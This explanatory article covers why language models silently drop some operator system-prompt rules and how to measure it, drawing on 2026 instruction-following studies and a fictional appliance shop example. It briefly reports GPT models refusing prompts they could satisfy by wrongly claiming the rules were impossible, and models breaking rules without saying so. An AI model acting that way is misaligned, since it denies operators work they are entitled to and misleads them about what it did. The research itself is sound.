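# Why language models drop some operator rules before others

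## Operator rules and the four explanations for dropping them

A language model is a computer program that writes text one word at a time, choosing each word based on how likely it is to follow the words so far. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained to carry on a conversation. Many businesses build products on these models, from shop help desks to programming tools. They usually steer the model with a system prompt, a list of standing instructions that their software places before every conversation. When the list is long, the model tends to follow some rules and drop others without mentioning it. There are four competing explanations: the model's limited capacity, a conflict between the rule and the model's trained habits, the wording of the rule, and differences between the prompts the model was trained on and those it receives in use.

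Take an invented shop, Pellwick Home, which sells kitchen appliances online. Its system prompt reads:

> You are the customer-service assistant of Pellwick Home.
> 1. Begin every reply with "Thank you for contacting Pellwick Home."
> 2. Write in ordinary paragraphs. Do not use bullet points.
> 3. Keep every reply under 80 words.
> 4. If a customer reports a damaged item, ask for the order number.
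> 5. Keep a warm but formal tone.
> 6. Do not mention other shops.
> 7. If a customer asks about a price, give it with tax included.
> 8. End every reply with an offer of further help.

A customer writes that her new kettle came with a cracked lid and asks how to send it back. The model produces this:

> Thank you for contacting Pellwick Home. I am sorry to hear that your kettle arrived with a cracked lid. You can return it free of charge:
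> - Pack the kettle in its original box.
> - Print the returns label from your account page.
> - Leave the parcel at any post office within 30 days.
>
> We will send a replacement as soon as the parcel reaches us. Is there anything else I can help you with?

The customer would probably be happy with this reply, but it breaks two rules. It gives the return steps as bullet points, against rule 2, and contains no request for the order number, against rule 4. Rule 7 didn't apply to the message, so it counts as neither kept nor broken. The reply complies with rule 6 because it names no other shop, but a model without that rule would be unlikely to name one either. When a model's output complies with a rule, the model might have produced the same output without it. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) presents a test designed around this problem for coding agents, which are models that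 write and run code over many steps.

Another problem with rule 5 is that no simple check can settle whether a tone is warm but formal. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) collected system prompts from two public platforms for custom chatbots and counted only instructions with an objective pass or fail, such as "Respond in English" but not "respond humorously". The term *operator rule* means an instruction that can be checked in this way. Mu and colleagues found an average of 5.1 per prompt, so Pellwick's list is slightly longer than average, but it is short compared with those in *Harness-IF*, where each task comes with 25 to 35 rules.

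A *dropped rule* is an applicable rule that the model could have followed but didn't, without saying so. The definition includes this silence because developers want models to say when they don't follow a rule. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, a model that cannot fulfil an instruction should say so explicitly and then try to follow the rest. A revision in August 2026 added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

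### Why a model follows a system prompt at all

The *operator* is the business or developer that deploys the model and sets its standing instructions. The term comes from Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), roughly Claude's equivalent of OpenAI's *Model Spec*. The *user* is whoever writes to the model in the conversation, here the customer with the kettle. OpenAI calls the operator's text a "developer" message and uses "system" for messages from OpenAI itself. Anthropic points out that operators often aren't watching the conversation live, and that users may not be able to see the operator's instructions. So when the model drops a rule, there may be nobody who can notice.

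Operators also tend to give rules without reasons. Anthropic imagines an airline whose prompt forbids the model from discussing current weather. A new employee would guess that the airline doesn't want to appear to predict delays, and Anthropic wants the model to give operators the same benefit of the doubt.

Software enforces the operator's rules only if the operator writes a separate check. The model receives the system prompt as text, in the same stream as the customer's message, with markers to show who wrote each part. Mu and colleagues write that the priority of the operator's text is "not directly programmed but learned". They also found that a model that follows a constraint well in the user's message does not always follow it as well in the system prompt.

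Further training can also undo what a model has learned. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two coding models, reports that without explicit practice in following instructions, later training tended to make the models forget the constraints in their system prompts. Over half of the tasks then earned no reward because the model had broken one of those constraints before its code was graded.

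### Attention and training

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. The two main parts of each layer are a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately, and *attention*, which brings in information from earlier positions. The model scores every earlier token for its relevance to the current position, then converts the scores into shares by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. It blends the contents of the tokens in those proportions. The shares always add up to one, so a larger share for one token leaves less for the others. If every token scored the same, a system prompt of 100 tokens would hold half of the attention after 100 tokens of conversation, a tenth after 900 and a hundredth after 9,900. This shrinkage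 is called *attention dilution*. Real models don't spread attention evenly, and they can learn to pick out a rule from far back. The other content in the text also matters. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) attributes most of the loss in long retrieval tasks to competing content that draws attention away from the right passage.

Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue a document but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example conversations. It then moves to reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scorer grades them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. *Rufus-Air*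 (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one such sequence at Amazon in unusual detail. Its eight stages are fine-tuning on nine million examples, then reinforcement learning for reasoning, coding, instruction following, three kinds of tool use, and finally the general quality of answers. Only the instruction-following stage mainly targets constraints and the system prompt. It raised the model's score on AdvancedIF, a test that includes system-prompt rules, from 45.5 to 62.9 per cent. But every later stage changes the same internal numbers, and all eight stages affect the model's *default behaviour*, which is what it does when no rule on the matter is given.

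### Four explanations

On the *capacity* explanation, a model drops a rule because it has too much else to keep track of, even if the rule itself is good. Kutomanov (2026) presents one version of this explanation in *Instruction Capacity*, borrowing from psychology the idea that short-term memory has a measurable limit. The paper defines a model's instruction capacity as the number of rules it can hold while applying them correctly at a given rate.

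The other form is about distance. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, fed open models from the Pythia and Qwen families pairs of prompts, some of which differed by a single word, followed each pair with the same long text, and measured how far apart the model's internal states remained. In the trained models each doubling of the distance cut the difference by roughly a third, although every token of the prompt was still in view. (Xiang's prompts were ordinary sentences, so the experiment shows a trace fading. It doesn't show a rule failing.)

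The capacity explanation predicts that models drop a rule more often as load increases, meaning the number of rules and other demands in one response, and as the response gets further from the rule. Compliance does fall as rules are added. For Pellwick, the model should follow the bullet ban when it is the only rule and the conversation is short, and start to break it as the shop adds rules or the conversation gets longer.

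Models may drop rules against bullet points for a different reason, which is that training has given them a strong formatting habit. They produce headings and bullet points that nobody requested, and *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) traces this to training text full of markdown, a simple notation for formatting. Anthropic's system prompt for Claude Opus 4.5, which Lawfare quotes, tells the model to leave out bullet points when a person asks it to, which suggests that the habit is hard to override. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes deliberate defaults as "overridable starting points", but other defaults are accidents of the training data. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tested Claude models for such accidents and found that Anthropic's published system prompts made them much rarer but did not eliminate them.

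The *default-conflict* explanation says that a rule fails because it opposes a habit of this sort. Its distinctive prediction is that the rule will fail even when it is the only one. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) comes close to a pure test. It gave a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 2,500 prompts to complete, such as "The capital of France is", and banned the obvious word. The only other rule was to answer in one word. When the model was less than 20 per cent likely to use the word without the ban, 5 per cent of its answers broke the ban. This rose to 44 per cent when the model was at least 80 per cent likely to use the word. The test involved no long list of rules or long conversation that could explain the increase.

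It is less clear how far this applies to bullet points, which are a matter of style and not a correct answer like "Paris". *The Last Fingerprint* itself reports that most markdown formatting disappears when the model is told to write prose. The gap is also smaller in the broader test by Huang and colleagues, who identified many of the defaults by running tasks without the rule. All 12 models they tested, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, scored 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points lower on rules that opposed a default than on rules overall.

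Perhaps Pellwick wrote the rule badly. The *wording* explanation covers salience, which is how strongly a rule stands out through its position, emphasis or source, and specificity, which is how exactly it says what must be done and when. It predicts that paraphrasing a rule changes the result even when the demand, load and distance stay the same. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with word counts in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*. Under the same automatic check, eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, produced the right length 49.5 per cent of the time when told to "Answer using exactly N words" and 28.9 per cent of the time when told to "Avoid using any number of words other than N".

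Negative phrasing can't be the whole explanation, because in a comparison on nine of the models, a fully positive sentence with the number at the end did 18.2 points worse than the original. All of these instructions were in the user's message, with no system prompt, so the results don't show how large the effect is for operator rules.

The remaining explanation, *training mismatch*, is that the model has learned to obey prompts like the ones it was trained on but does not reliably obey others. Chang and colleagues trained on single-message prompts with two to six constraints each, while a deployed system prompt can hold dozens. OpenAI acknowledges that no training process covers every situation, and that a model can give the right answers in training for reasons that fail in a new setting. If this explanation is right, failures should begin where prompts go beyond what the model was trained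 on.

A training gap looks a lot like a capacity limit, since both predict trouble with long prompts. The developer could tell them apart by training the same design on longer prompts. Failures should then begin at a greater prompt length if the cause was a training gap, but at roughly the same length if it was a capacity limit. Outsiders can seldom check, because, as Mu and colleagues note, few developers share details of the data they use to teach models to follow system prompts.

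### Why several causes can act at once

The four explanations compete to account for any single dropped rule, but all of them could be true. Rule 2 has to overcome a habit. Distance and load may weaken the rule's influence, clumsy wording may make it weak from the start, and too little practice may leave the model bad at sustaining it over a long prompt. The stronger the habit, the more influence the rule needs. Rana observed both the habit and a rule's influence inside Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When a ban failed, the feed-forward networks in the last layers favored the forbidden word more strongly than when the ban held, and attention suppressed the word less.

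The causes may also have different effects, with load determining how many rules a model drops, and habit and wording determining which ones. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) includes prompts with many rules that no answer could satisfy together, and on those prompts the models dropped the hardest rules first and kept the easiest. So an experiment in which a ban fails after a tenth rule is added doesn't prove that the tenth rule was the only cause. The model's habit may already have made the ban harder to follow, but not enough to make it fail.

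*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) compared the written instructions in real coding projects with what coding agents then did. The agents followed the instructions more often than not, but the instructions split sharply into those they followed consistently and those they essentially never followed. Average compliance is therefore little reassurance to someone who relies on a particular rule.

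Suppose Pellwick's warehouse can't match a returned kettle to a sale without the order number, so rule 4 is the one that costs the shop money when the model drops it. If the other seven rules are competing with it, deleting a few of them should get the model to follow it again. If the cause is the phrasing, or a trained habit of going straight to the solution, the shop will lose those rules without fixing the problem. A wrong diagnosis can also make an inadequate test look reassuring. An operator might try rule 4 on one short message and see the model ask for the order number. The operator has then learned something about habit and wording, but not whether the model will still ask when the customer first mentions the cracked lid forty messages into a conversation.

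## Measuring which rules go first

A model can break a rule often for reasons unrelated to the other rules in its prompt. Suppose the Pellwick model uses bullet points in 30 of 100 replies when the prompt contains all eight rules, including a ban on bullet points. If it also uses them in 28 of 100 replies when the ban is the only rule, the other seven rules have made almost no difference. To find out which rules go first, an experimenter has to test each rule at least twice, once alone and once with the other rules.

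### Pass rates and retention

The experimenter starts with customer messages to which the rule applies. For rule 4, every message has to report a damaged item. The model answers each message with only that rule in its system prompt, and a program checks the replies. The share that pass is the *single-rule baseline*. The experimenter then adds other rules, gives the model the same messages and runs the same check.

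Let p(k) be the *per-rule pass rate* of one rule when the prompt contains k rules in total. Then:

p(k) = replies that keep the rule ÷ replies to which the rule applies

retention at k rules = p(k) ÷ p(1)

Here p(1) is the single-rule baseline. If a ban on bullet points has a pass rate of 96 per cent alone and 72 per cent among eight rules, its retention is 0.75. In the example above, where the pass rate fell only from 72 to 70 per cent, retention is 0.97.

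The *all-rules pass rate* gives no credit for a reply that keeps most of the rules:

all-rules pass rate = replies that keep every applicable rule ÷ all replies

The all-rules pass rate, the share of replies that keep every rule, can be very different from the average per-rule pass rate. Suppose a prompt has five rules and the model keeps each of them in eight replies out of ten. The average per-rule pass rate is then 80 per cent, and there are ten breaches in all. If the breaches all fall in the same two replies, the all-rules pass rate is also 80 per cent. If each breach falls in a different reply, it is zero. If the breaches are unrelated to each other, it should be about 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent.

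The baseline addresses a problem that Kutomanov identifies in most earlier work. A prompt with ten rules may score lower than a prompt with two because it has more rules or because its rules are harder. Kutomanov avoids this problem by making every rule an instruction to replace one word with another in a meaningless text. This isolates the effect of the number of rules, but it can't show which kinds of rules models drop first. Measuring that requires rules that differ, each with its own baseline.

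### An experiment with up to twelve rules

Mariya Vasileva ran this comparison on 15 models and 36 types of rule in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (August 2026 version). The models were GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5; Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7; Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite; three Llama models; Qwen 3 235B; DeepSeek V4 Pro; Kimi K2.6; and Grok 4.1. A typical prompt asked for a short essay on renewable energy, with one to twelve rules in random order. The rules might require the essay to have exactly three paragraphs, avoid the letter "e" and include the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind".

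Some combinations of rules are impossible, such as exactly three sentences whose first letters spell a five-letter word. Vasileva's software filtered these out before testing, rejecting about 98 per cent of the twelve-rule combinations it drew. The experiment also included a separate set of deliberately impossible prompts. In total there were 369,753 checks of single rules, 314,108 of them on prompts that a model could satisfy. All the rules were in the same prompt as the essay topic, so the results show the effect of the number of rules, but not whether models treat an operator's rules differently.

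Averaged over the models, the per-rule pass rate fell gently. It was about 71 per cent with one rule, 41 per cent with eight and 29 per cent with twelve. The all-rules pass rate collapsed, to 5.7 per cent at eight rules and 1.4 per cent at twelve. Vasileva fitted a simple formula to the results for one to eight rules:

average per-rule pass rate at k rules = 72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

Each added rule reduces the average to about 92 per cent of its previous value. The formula predicted the results for nine to twelve rules to within 0.2 percentage points on average, but it describes individual models much less well. GPT-5.5 started at 98.4 per cent and was still at 80.2 per cent with eight rules, while DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 80.8 to 28.0 per cent by the fourth rule. Claude Opus 4.7 did better with three rules (84.8 per cent) than with one (78.9 per cent).

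The rules differed as much as the models did. This selection shows each rule's pass rate when given alone, its average pass rate over all loads, and a "gap" explained below.

| Rule | Alone (%) | Average over all loads (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not use a given word | 98 | 90 | 10 |
| Do not use digits | 99 | 83 | 16 |
| Include certain words | 98 | 80 | 2 |
| Include a list of exactly N bullet points | 99 | 67 | 3 |
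| Write exactly N sentences | 100 | 54 | 20 |
| Do not use a given letter | 47 | 51 | 49 |
| Write exactly N paragraphs | 100 | 40 | 20 |
| Start each sentence with the last word of the one before | 86 | 30 | 23 |
| Never use the same word twice | 47 | 28 | 50 |

Vasileva sorts the rules into eight groups. The structural group covers the shape of the text, such as its number of words, sentences or paragraphs, and the lexical group covers which words and letters appear. With each added rule, compliance with structural rules fell by 7.3 per cent of its single-rule baseline, about twice the 3.6 per cent for lexical rules. Compliance with the rule that chains sentences together by their last words was below half its baseline with four rules in the prompt. Compliance with the acrostic rule, which requires the first letters of the sentences to spell a word, fell below half its baseline at six,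 although models followed it 99 per cent of the time when it was the only rule.

With eight or more rules in the prompt, three rules still had more than 80 per cent of their baseline: the ban on a letter (95 per cent), the ban on a word (89 per cent) and the ban on repeating any pair of neighbouring words (86 per cent). A rule can have high retention and still be broken often. Models broke the letter ban more often than not even when it was the only rule, so compliance had less room to fall. When they did break it, the first slip came in the opening fifth of the response 70 per cent of the time. Vasileva takes this to mean that models use the letter almost at once or not at all, so a longer list of rules has little further effect.

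Some of these failures also fall outside the definition of a dropped rule because they were not silent. When GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro failed a prompt whose rules could be met, they refused about half the time, usually by wrongly claiming that the rules could not be met. An operator could at least see that something had happened. The Llama models and Grok 4.1 refused less than 1 per cent of the time when they failed such prompts, and otherwise wrote an essay that broke the rules.

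### What predicts the order

The gap in the table comes from a second score that gives partial credit. If the target is 50 words and the model writes 48, the response fails the rule but gets a partial score of about 0.96. The gap is the average partial score minus the pass rate. Vasileva interprets a large gap as a sign that the model understands the rule but can't keep to it for the length of the response. She also reports that the gap is the best predictor of how quickly compliance with a rule falls under load. The rank correlation between the gap and the rule's slope under load is −0.584, where −1 would mean that compliance always fell faster for rules with larger gaps.

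The gap is the best predictor of the slope, but only by a little. The single-rule baseline has a correlation of +0.566 with the same slope, so rules that are easy alone tend to hold up better when combined with others. With only 36 rules, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap's correlation runs from −0.767 to −0.302, so the two predictors are practically tied. The gap also has an unfair advantage, because it includes the pass rates under load that it is supposed to predict. If adding rules turns many successes into near misses, the slope gets steeper and the gap gets wider.

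In an earlier version of the paper, with 30 rules and 14 models, Vasileva found no link between the order of dropping and single-rule difficulty (a correlation of −0.03). This looked like good evidence for a general limit on capacity, since it suggested that load had an effect that the difficulty of the rules could not explain. The later result removes much of that support. The group that models dropped fastest was also different in the earlier version: relational rules, such as putting animals in order from a set of clues, lost 2.4 times as much as lexical ones. The two versions differ in their rules, models and checking programs, so it isn't clear which of these changed the answer. In both versions, models keep simple rules about words better than most others.

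### Do rules fail independently?

Two failures are independent if responses that break one rule are no more or less likely to break the other. If a model could follow one rule only by breaking another, responses that broke the bullet ban would be more likely to keep the word limit. When failures are independent, there is no such trade-off within a response, and the all-rules pass rate is the product of the per-rule pass rates.

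Vasileva argues that failures are nearly independent. She measures this with the phi coefficient, which is 0 for two unrelated yes-or-no outcomes and 1 for two that always go together. Across 601 pairs of rules the average was 0.067, and only one pair showed a notable trade-off. Most pairs with high values depended on the same feature of the text. For example, the acrostic and the exact sentence count had a coefficient of 0.50, because a response with the wrong number of sentences breaks both.

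Her headline figures seem to contradict this. At eight rules, the average per-rule pass rate was about 41 per cent, and 0.41 to the eighth power is 0.08 per cent. The measured rate of passing all eight rules was 5.7 per cent, about 70 times as high.

Part of the difference comes from averaging over models that perform very differently. Suppose one model keeps each rule 80 per cent of the time and another never keeps any. Their average is 40 per cent, which would imply that 0.07 per cent of responses pass all eight rules. But the first model passes all eight 17 per cent of the time, so the true average is more than 8 per cent, even though that model's failures are independent. Doing the calculation separately for each of the 15 models in Vasileva's data and then averaging the results gives 1.5 per cent. GPT-5.5 alone accounts for three quarters of that.

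Averaging over unlike *rules* doesn't raise the expected result in the same way. If each prompt gets a random mixture of easy and hard rules, the hard rules lower the result on the same prompts where the easy ones raise it. The expected result would rise only if easy rules tended to end up in the same prompts. The filter could have grouped them this way, since it rejected about 82 per cent of combinations at eight rules.

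So at least some of the remaining difference, from 1.5 to 5.7 per cent, probably comes from responses that fail as a whole. Vasileva asked the models to put their final answer between markers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so only 47 per cent of the time. Without the markers, the program scored everything the model had written, including its working, and many rules failed together. Refusals also tend to fail several rules at once, because a refusal is unlikely to contain three paragraphs and the word "solar". Even weak correlations between rules add up, because a prompt with eight rules has 28 pairs. Under the beta-binomial, a standard formula for correlated outcomes, a correlation of 0.067 between every pair would raise the chance of passing all eight rules from 17 to about 24 per cent for a model with GPT-5.5's per-rule pass rate of 80.2 per cent.

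Vasileva also compared the all-rules pass rate with a prediction built from each rule's own pass rate. The measured rate was higher at every load from one to eleven rules, and the largest difference, 26 points, was at one rule. A sound prediction would have matched the measured rate exactly at one rule, because there were no other rules to affect the result. The comparison therefore can't settle whether rules fail independently.

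Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *When Instructions Multiply*. They gave ten models from 2024 and early 2025 the same 216 writing tasks with one to ten compatible rules, and used a program to check every rule. For six of the models, they also predicted how often a response would follow all the rules in its prompt. With ten rules, multiplying the pass rates that each rule had on its own gave an average error of 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. Multiplying the pass rates that the same rules had in ten-rule prompts gave an average error of only 0.02.

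GPT-4o kept rules 94 per cent of the time when they were given alone and 85 per cent of the time when they were given in a set of ten. If breaches were independent, it would keep all ten rules about 54 per cent of the time at the first rate and about 20 per cent at the second. The measured figure was 21 per cent. Adding rules therefore made each rule less reliable, but the breaches were almost independent of one another. This is stronger evidence for near-independence than Vasileva's pooled averages, though it comes from older models and easier rules.

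The same researchers found a case where one rule accounted for nearly all the failures. In a coding test with six style rules, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept lines under 80 characters 97 per cent of the time when that was the only rule, but 2 per cent of the time when the other five were added. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 99 to 20 per cent. With six rules, Claude's average per-rule pass rate was 80 per cent, but it followed all six only 1 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for GPT-4o. The other five rules required a licence notice and a description of every function, both of which put long lines of English into the file. The drop in line-length compliance may therefore have depended on which rules were added rather than how many, which is also Kutomanov's point.

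Repeated attempts at the same prompt may not be independent, even when the rules are. When Vasileva let three models try each prompt five times and counted the best attempt, they gained only about two fifths of what independent attempts would have given, because they kept failing the same prompts. An operator who wants to measure how often a model follows a rule therefore learns more from 100 different customer messages than from ten messages sent ten times each.

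### The choice of scale

Even with perfect measurements, "drops first" can mean different things. Take two invented rules and compare their pass rates alone and among eight rules.

| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 70% | 99% |
| Among eight rules | 50% | 95% |
| Loss in percentage points | 20 | 4 |
| Retention | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Loss in log-odds | 0.85 | 1.65 |

Rule A loses more percentage points and has lower retention, so it seems to go first, but the last row, which uses log-odds, reverses the order. The odds of keeping a rule are the number of times the model keeps it for each time it breaks it. They fall from 2.3 to 1 for rule A, a factor of 2.3, and from 99 to 19 for rule B, a factor of 5.2. Log-odds are the natural logarithms of these odds, so equal differences in log-odds correspond to equal ratios of odds. Breaches also rose proportionally more for rule B, from 1 to 5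 in every 100 replies, while rule A's less than doubled.

Percentage points suit an operator who cares about the number of bad replies. Over 10,000 replies, the extra load causes 2,000 more breaches of rule A but only 400 more of rule B. Someone looking for causes may prefer log-odds, because a rule that starts at 99 per cent needs a much bigger disturbance before its pass rate visibly moves. The problem is familiar in psychology, where *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* warns that two influences can appear to interact on one scale and add up on another. If rule A is more sensitive to load on only one scale, that is weak evidence that load affects it in a special way.

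Some of Vasileva's results look different in log-odds. By retention, the ban on a word (89 per cent) held up slightly better than the ban on repeated word pairs (86 per cent). But the word ban fell from 98 to 87 per cent, a loss of about 2 in log-odds, while the ban on repeated pairs fell from 51 to 44 per cent, a loss of only 0.3. Her finding that structural rules go twice as fast as lexical ones also uses retention, and the ratio might not be two on another scale.

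Log-odds are infinite for a rule that the model never breaks and unreliable for one that it breaks very rarely. If the Pellwick model breaks a rule once in 100 replies when it is the only rule and five times in 100 when it is one of eight, the difference could easily be luck. Rules with high baselines therefore need many more test messages than rules that fail often.

### Checking by program and by judge model

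All of these numbers depend on who or what decides whether a response kept a rule. Many researchers use a judge model, a language model that grades another model's answers. This is quick and works for any rule, but Harada and colleagues found that it can hide most of the effect of adding rules. With five rules, the all-rules pass rate was 0.574 according to a program and 0.815 according to GPT-4o as a judge. With ten rules, the program's figure was 0.213 and the judge's was 0.657. (The program's figures match GPT-4o's own results, so GPT-4o was apparently grading its own answers.) Doubling the number of rules actually reduced the share of good responses by nearly two thirds, but the judge's figures showed a drop of only about a fifth.

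When there are many rules, a judge's small errors on each one can produce a large error in the all-rules pass rate. Suppose a model follows each of ten rules 85 per cent of the time and the judge misses half of the breaches. Each rule then appears to pass 92.5 per cent of the time, which is only 7.5 points too high. But if the failures are independent, the all-rules pass rate appears to be 46 per cent when it is really 20.

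GPT-4o is an old model, and newer judges may well be better. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested judges including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 653 individual rules that people had already labelled. Judges with strong overall scores were not equally reliable at spotting the rarer cases, where a response broke a rule or only partly kept it. The responses fully kept 555 of the 653 rules, so a judge that always answered "yes" would be right 85 per cent of the time without finding a single dropped rule. Consistent verdicts don't guarantee that a judge is reliable either. According to *The Stability Trap* (2026), a judge can repeatedly reach the same verdict while giving different reasons for it.

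Programs make mistakes too, but people can find and fix them. Vasileva checked the 55,962 failures recorded in the 30-rule data and found a problem with 5,733 of them, or about one in ten. In most of these, the model had followed the rule and then talked about it. For example, a model would write an essay without the letter "j", then add a note saying it had avoided the letter "j", and the program would fail it for the note. In the later experiment, Vasileva scored only the marked answer where there was one, and corrected several other errors. Programs can also pass responses that should fail. When a rule required blocks of code, 82 per cent of the responses that passed contained empty blocks.

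The token limit on responses can also distort the results. Claude Opus 4.7 came tenth out of the 15 models when its working and answer were limited to 4,096 tokens, but second when the limit was 16,384. A response that is cut off will break any rule about how it should end, and an experimenter who doesn't notice the cutoff will count this as a dropped rule.

*The Stability Trap* recommends using code to check everything that code can decide and keeping judge models for matters such as tone. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) describes a test that divides the work this way, using programs to check format and wording and GPT-4o-mini to check rules about meaning. The judge's agreement with human graders was 0.82, so judges can be useful where there is no alternative.

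A few lines of code can check most of Pellwick's rules. A program can look for the opening sentence, count the words and search for lines that begin with a hyphen or an asterisk, since models use both for bullets. Rule 4 is harder to check because a search for "order number" would pass a reply that says "Your order number is in your confirmation email", even though the model hasn't asked the customer for anything. The shop could use a judge model for this rule, but somebody should read a sample of the replies and compare their own verdicts with the judge's. The sample should include plenty of replies in which the model didn't ask for the order number.

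## Ruling out rules that clash and rules no longer in view

Before asking why a model dropped a rule, an operator should check that the model could have followed it. Two rules may contradict each other, so that every reply breaks one of them. Or the rule may no longer be in the text the model receives, which can happen when software shortens a long conversation. In both cases, the reply looks the same as one where the model dropped a rule it could have followed.

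One good reply is enough to prove that a set of rules can be kept. For the customer with the cracked kettle, this one keeps all of Pellwick's:

> Thank you for contacting Pellwick Home. I am sorry that your kettle arrived with a cracked lid. Please send us your order number, then pack the kettle in its original box, attach the returns label from your account page and leave the parcel at any post office within 30 days. Is there anything else I can help you with?

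The model therefore did drop rules when it used bullet points and failed to ask for the order number. Another message could make the same rules clash. If a customer asked for the prices of fifty kettles, no reply could give them all (rule 7) in under 80 words (rule 3).

### Sets of rules that no reply can satisfy

Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, tested what happens when nobody checks for clashes. They wrote 22 rules that a program can verify, such as "use at most 50 words", "begin with 'Answer:'" and "avoid the word 'however'". They then drew random sets of 1 to 20 rules, 30 sets at each of seven sizes, and gave each set to three models with ten requests for advice. This is the average per-rule pass rate at four of the sizes:

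| Rules in the prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| 5 | 83% | 82% | 85% |
| 16 | 62% | 54% | 26% |
| 20 | 60% | 43% | 20% |

The results were similar on maths problems. On coding tasks, GPT-5-mini did much better and almost tied with Sonnet at 20 rules (44 and 45 per cent).

Anand and Chattaraj left impossible sets in on purpose, because operators don't screen their prompts either. Their main example is a set of eight rules that they gave to GPT-5-mini. One rule asked for JSON, a strict data format that wraps text in braces and quotation marks. The model kept four of the eight rules:

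| Rule | Kept? | On the list of clashes with JSON? |
|---|---|---|
| Output valid JSON | Yes | – |
| Mention a year | Yes | No |
| Use at most 50 words | Yes | No |
| Use the word "therefore" | Yes | No |
| End with a separate "Summary:" line | No | Yes |
| Include a section headed "Assumptions" | No | Yes |
| Make the first line a title of at most ten words | No | No |
| Write entirely in lower case | No | No |

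According to the paper, the JSON rule made all four of the broken rules impossible. But the paper's own list of impossible pairs contains only two of them. A valid JSON object can't have a separate line after it or a heading inside it, but it can be short and in lower case. For example, GPT-5-mini could have written:

`{"advice": "rates rose in 2021, therefore save more now"}`

This keeps six of the eight rules, the most any reply could keep. Giving up JSON wouldn't help, because the capital letter in "Summary:" breaks the lower-case rule. So two of the four failures were unavoidable, and the other two were dropped rules.

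The same reasoning gives a rough limit for the whole benchmark. The 22 rules form 231 pairs, of which the paper lists 15 as impossible. Nine of these involve JSON, three combine the lower-case rule with a phrase containing a capital letter, two involve wrapping the whole reply in a code block, and one combines a 50-word maximum with a 150-word minimum. A reply can therefore follow at most 18 of the 22 rules (82 per cent), or at most 12 (55 per cent) if it follows the JSON rule. The limits for random sets of 20 rules are nearly the same.

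At 20 rules, then, at least 18 of the 40 percentage points that Sonnet lost were unavoidable. A model that always kept the JSON rule could average only about 55 per cent, slightly less than Sonnet's 60, so Sonnet probably broke that rule in some replies. Clashes explain less of GPT-5-mini's fall to 20 per cent, because it could have reached that 55 per cent even if it had always kept the JSON rule.

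A second experiment confirms that GPT-5-mini could have done better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote each set of rules as a grouped checklist, with notes on which rule to prioritise where two conflicted. With 20 rules, this raised GPT-5-mini's pass rate from 20 to 32 per cent, although the requirements were the same. Reordering the rules or making the prompt longer raised it only to 21 per cent. Sonnet's own results did not improve with the rewritten rules.

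Clashes can also distort the order in which rules seem to fail. The four rules whose pass rates fell fastest required JSON, exactly five bullet points, an opening "Answer:" and a closing "Summary:" line. All four are on the list of impossible pairs. Two of the three rules that held up best, the bans on "however" and on question marks, aren't on it. The formatting rules fail partly because they contradict each other, so an operator who looked only at the pass rates might overestimate how bad models are at formatting.

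### Pairs that fail although both rules could be kept

Anand and Chattaraj also looked for conflicts among the 216 pairs of rules that a single reply could satisfy. For each pair, they multiplied the rates at which a model kept each rule alone to predict how often it would keep both, then compared this with how often it did. Sonnet always kept "exactly five bullet points" and "include an Assumptions section with at least two items" when given either rule alone. It never kept both together, although it could have by putting two of the five bullets in the Assumptions section.

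About 12 per cent of the satisfiable pairs did significantly worse than predicted, though this figure is shaky because it falls outside the paper's own 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.6 to 11.6 per cent. Many pairs did better than predicted. Sonnet had 26 such conflicts and 42 pairs that it followed together more often than predicted, often because one rule made the other easier to follow. For example, a required section gives the model somewhere to put the sources that another rule asks for.

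In their abstract, Anand and Chattaraj attribute the collapse to conflicts between pairs of rules, but their data don't support this for GPT-5-mini, the model that collapsed most. It had 23 conflicts among satisfiable pairs, compared with 34 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In an appendix, they attribute GPT-5-mini's collapse to the accumulation of rules instead.

### Which rule the model gives up

When two rules contradict each other, models fairly consistently break the same one. Vasileva tested this with 444 deliberately impossible prompts in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*. The table shows five of the clashes, with each rule's pass rate in the clash and, in brackets, its pass rate when it was the only rule.

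| Rule kept more often | Rule kept less often |
|---|---|
| Include certain words: 73–100% (98%) | Avoid a letter those words contain: 0–7% (47%) |
| Use no digits: 84–91% (99%) | Include numbers with a given total: 0% (49%) |
| Alternate long and short sentences: 56% (87%) | Make each sentence longer than the last: 7% (52%) |
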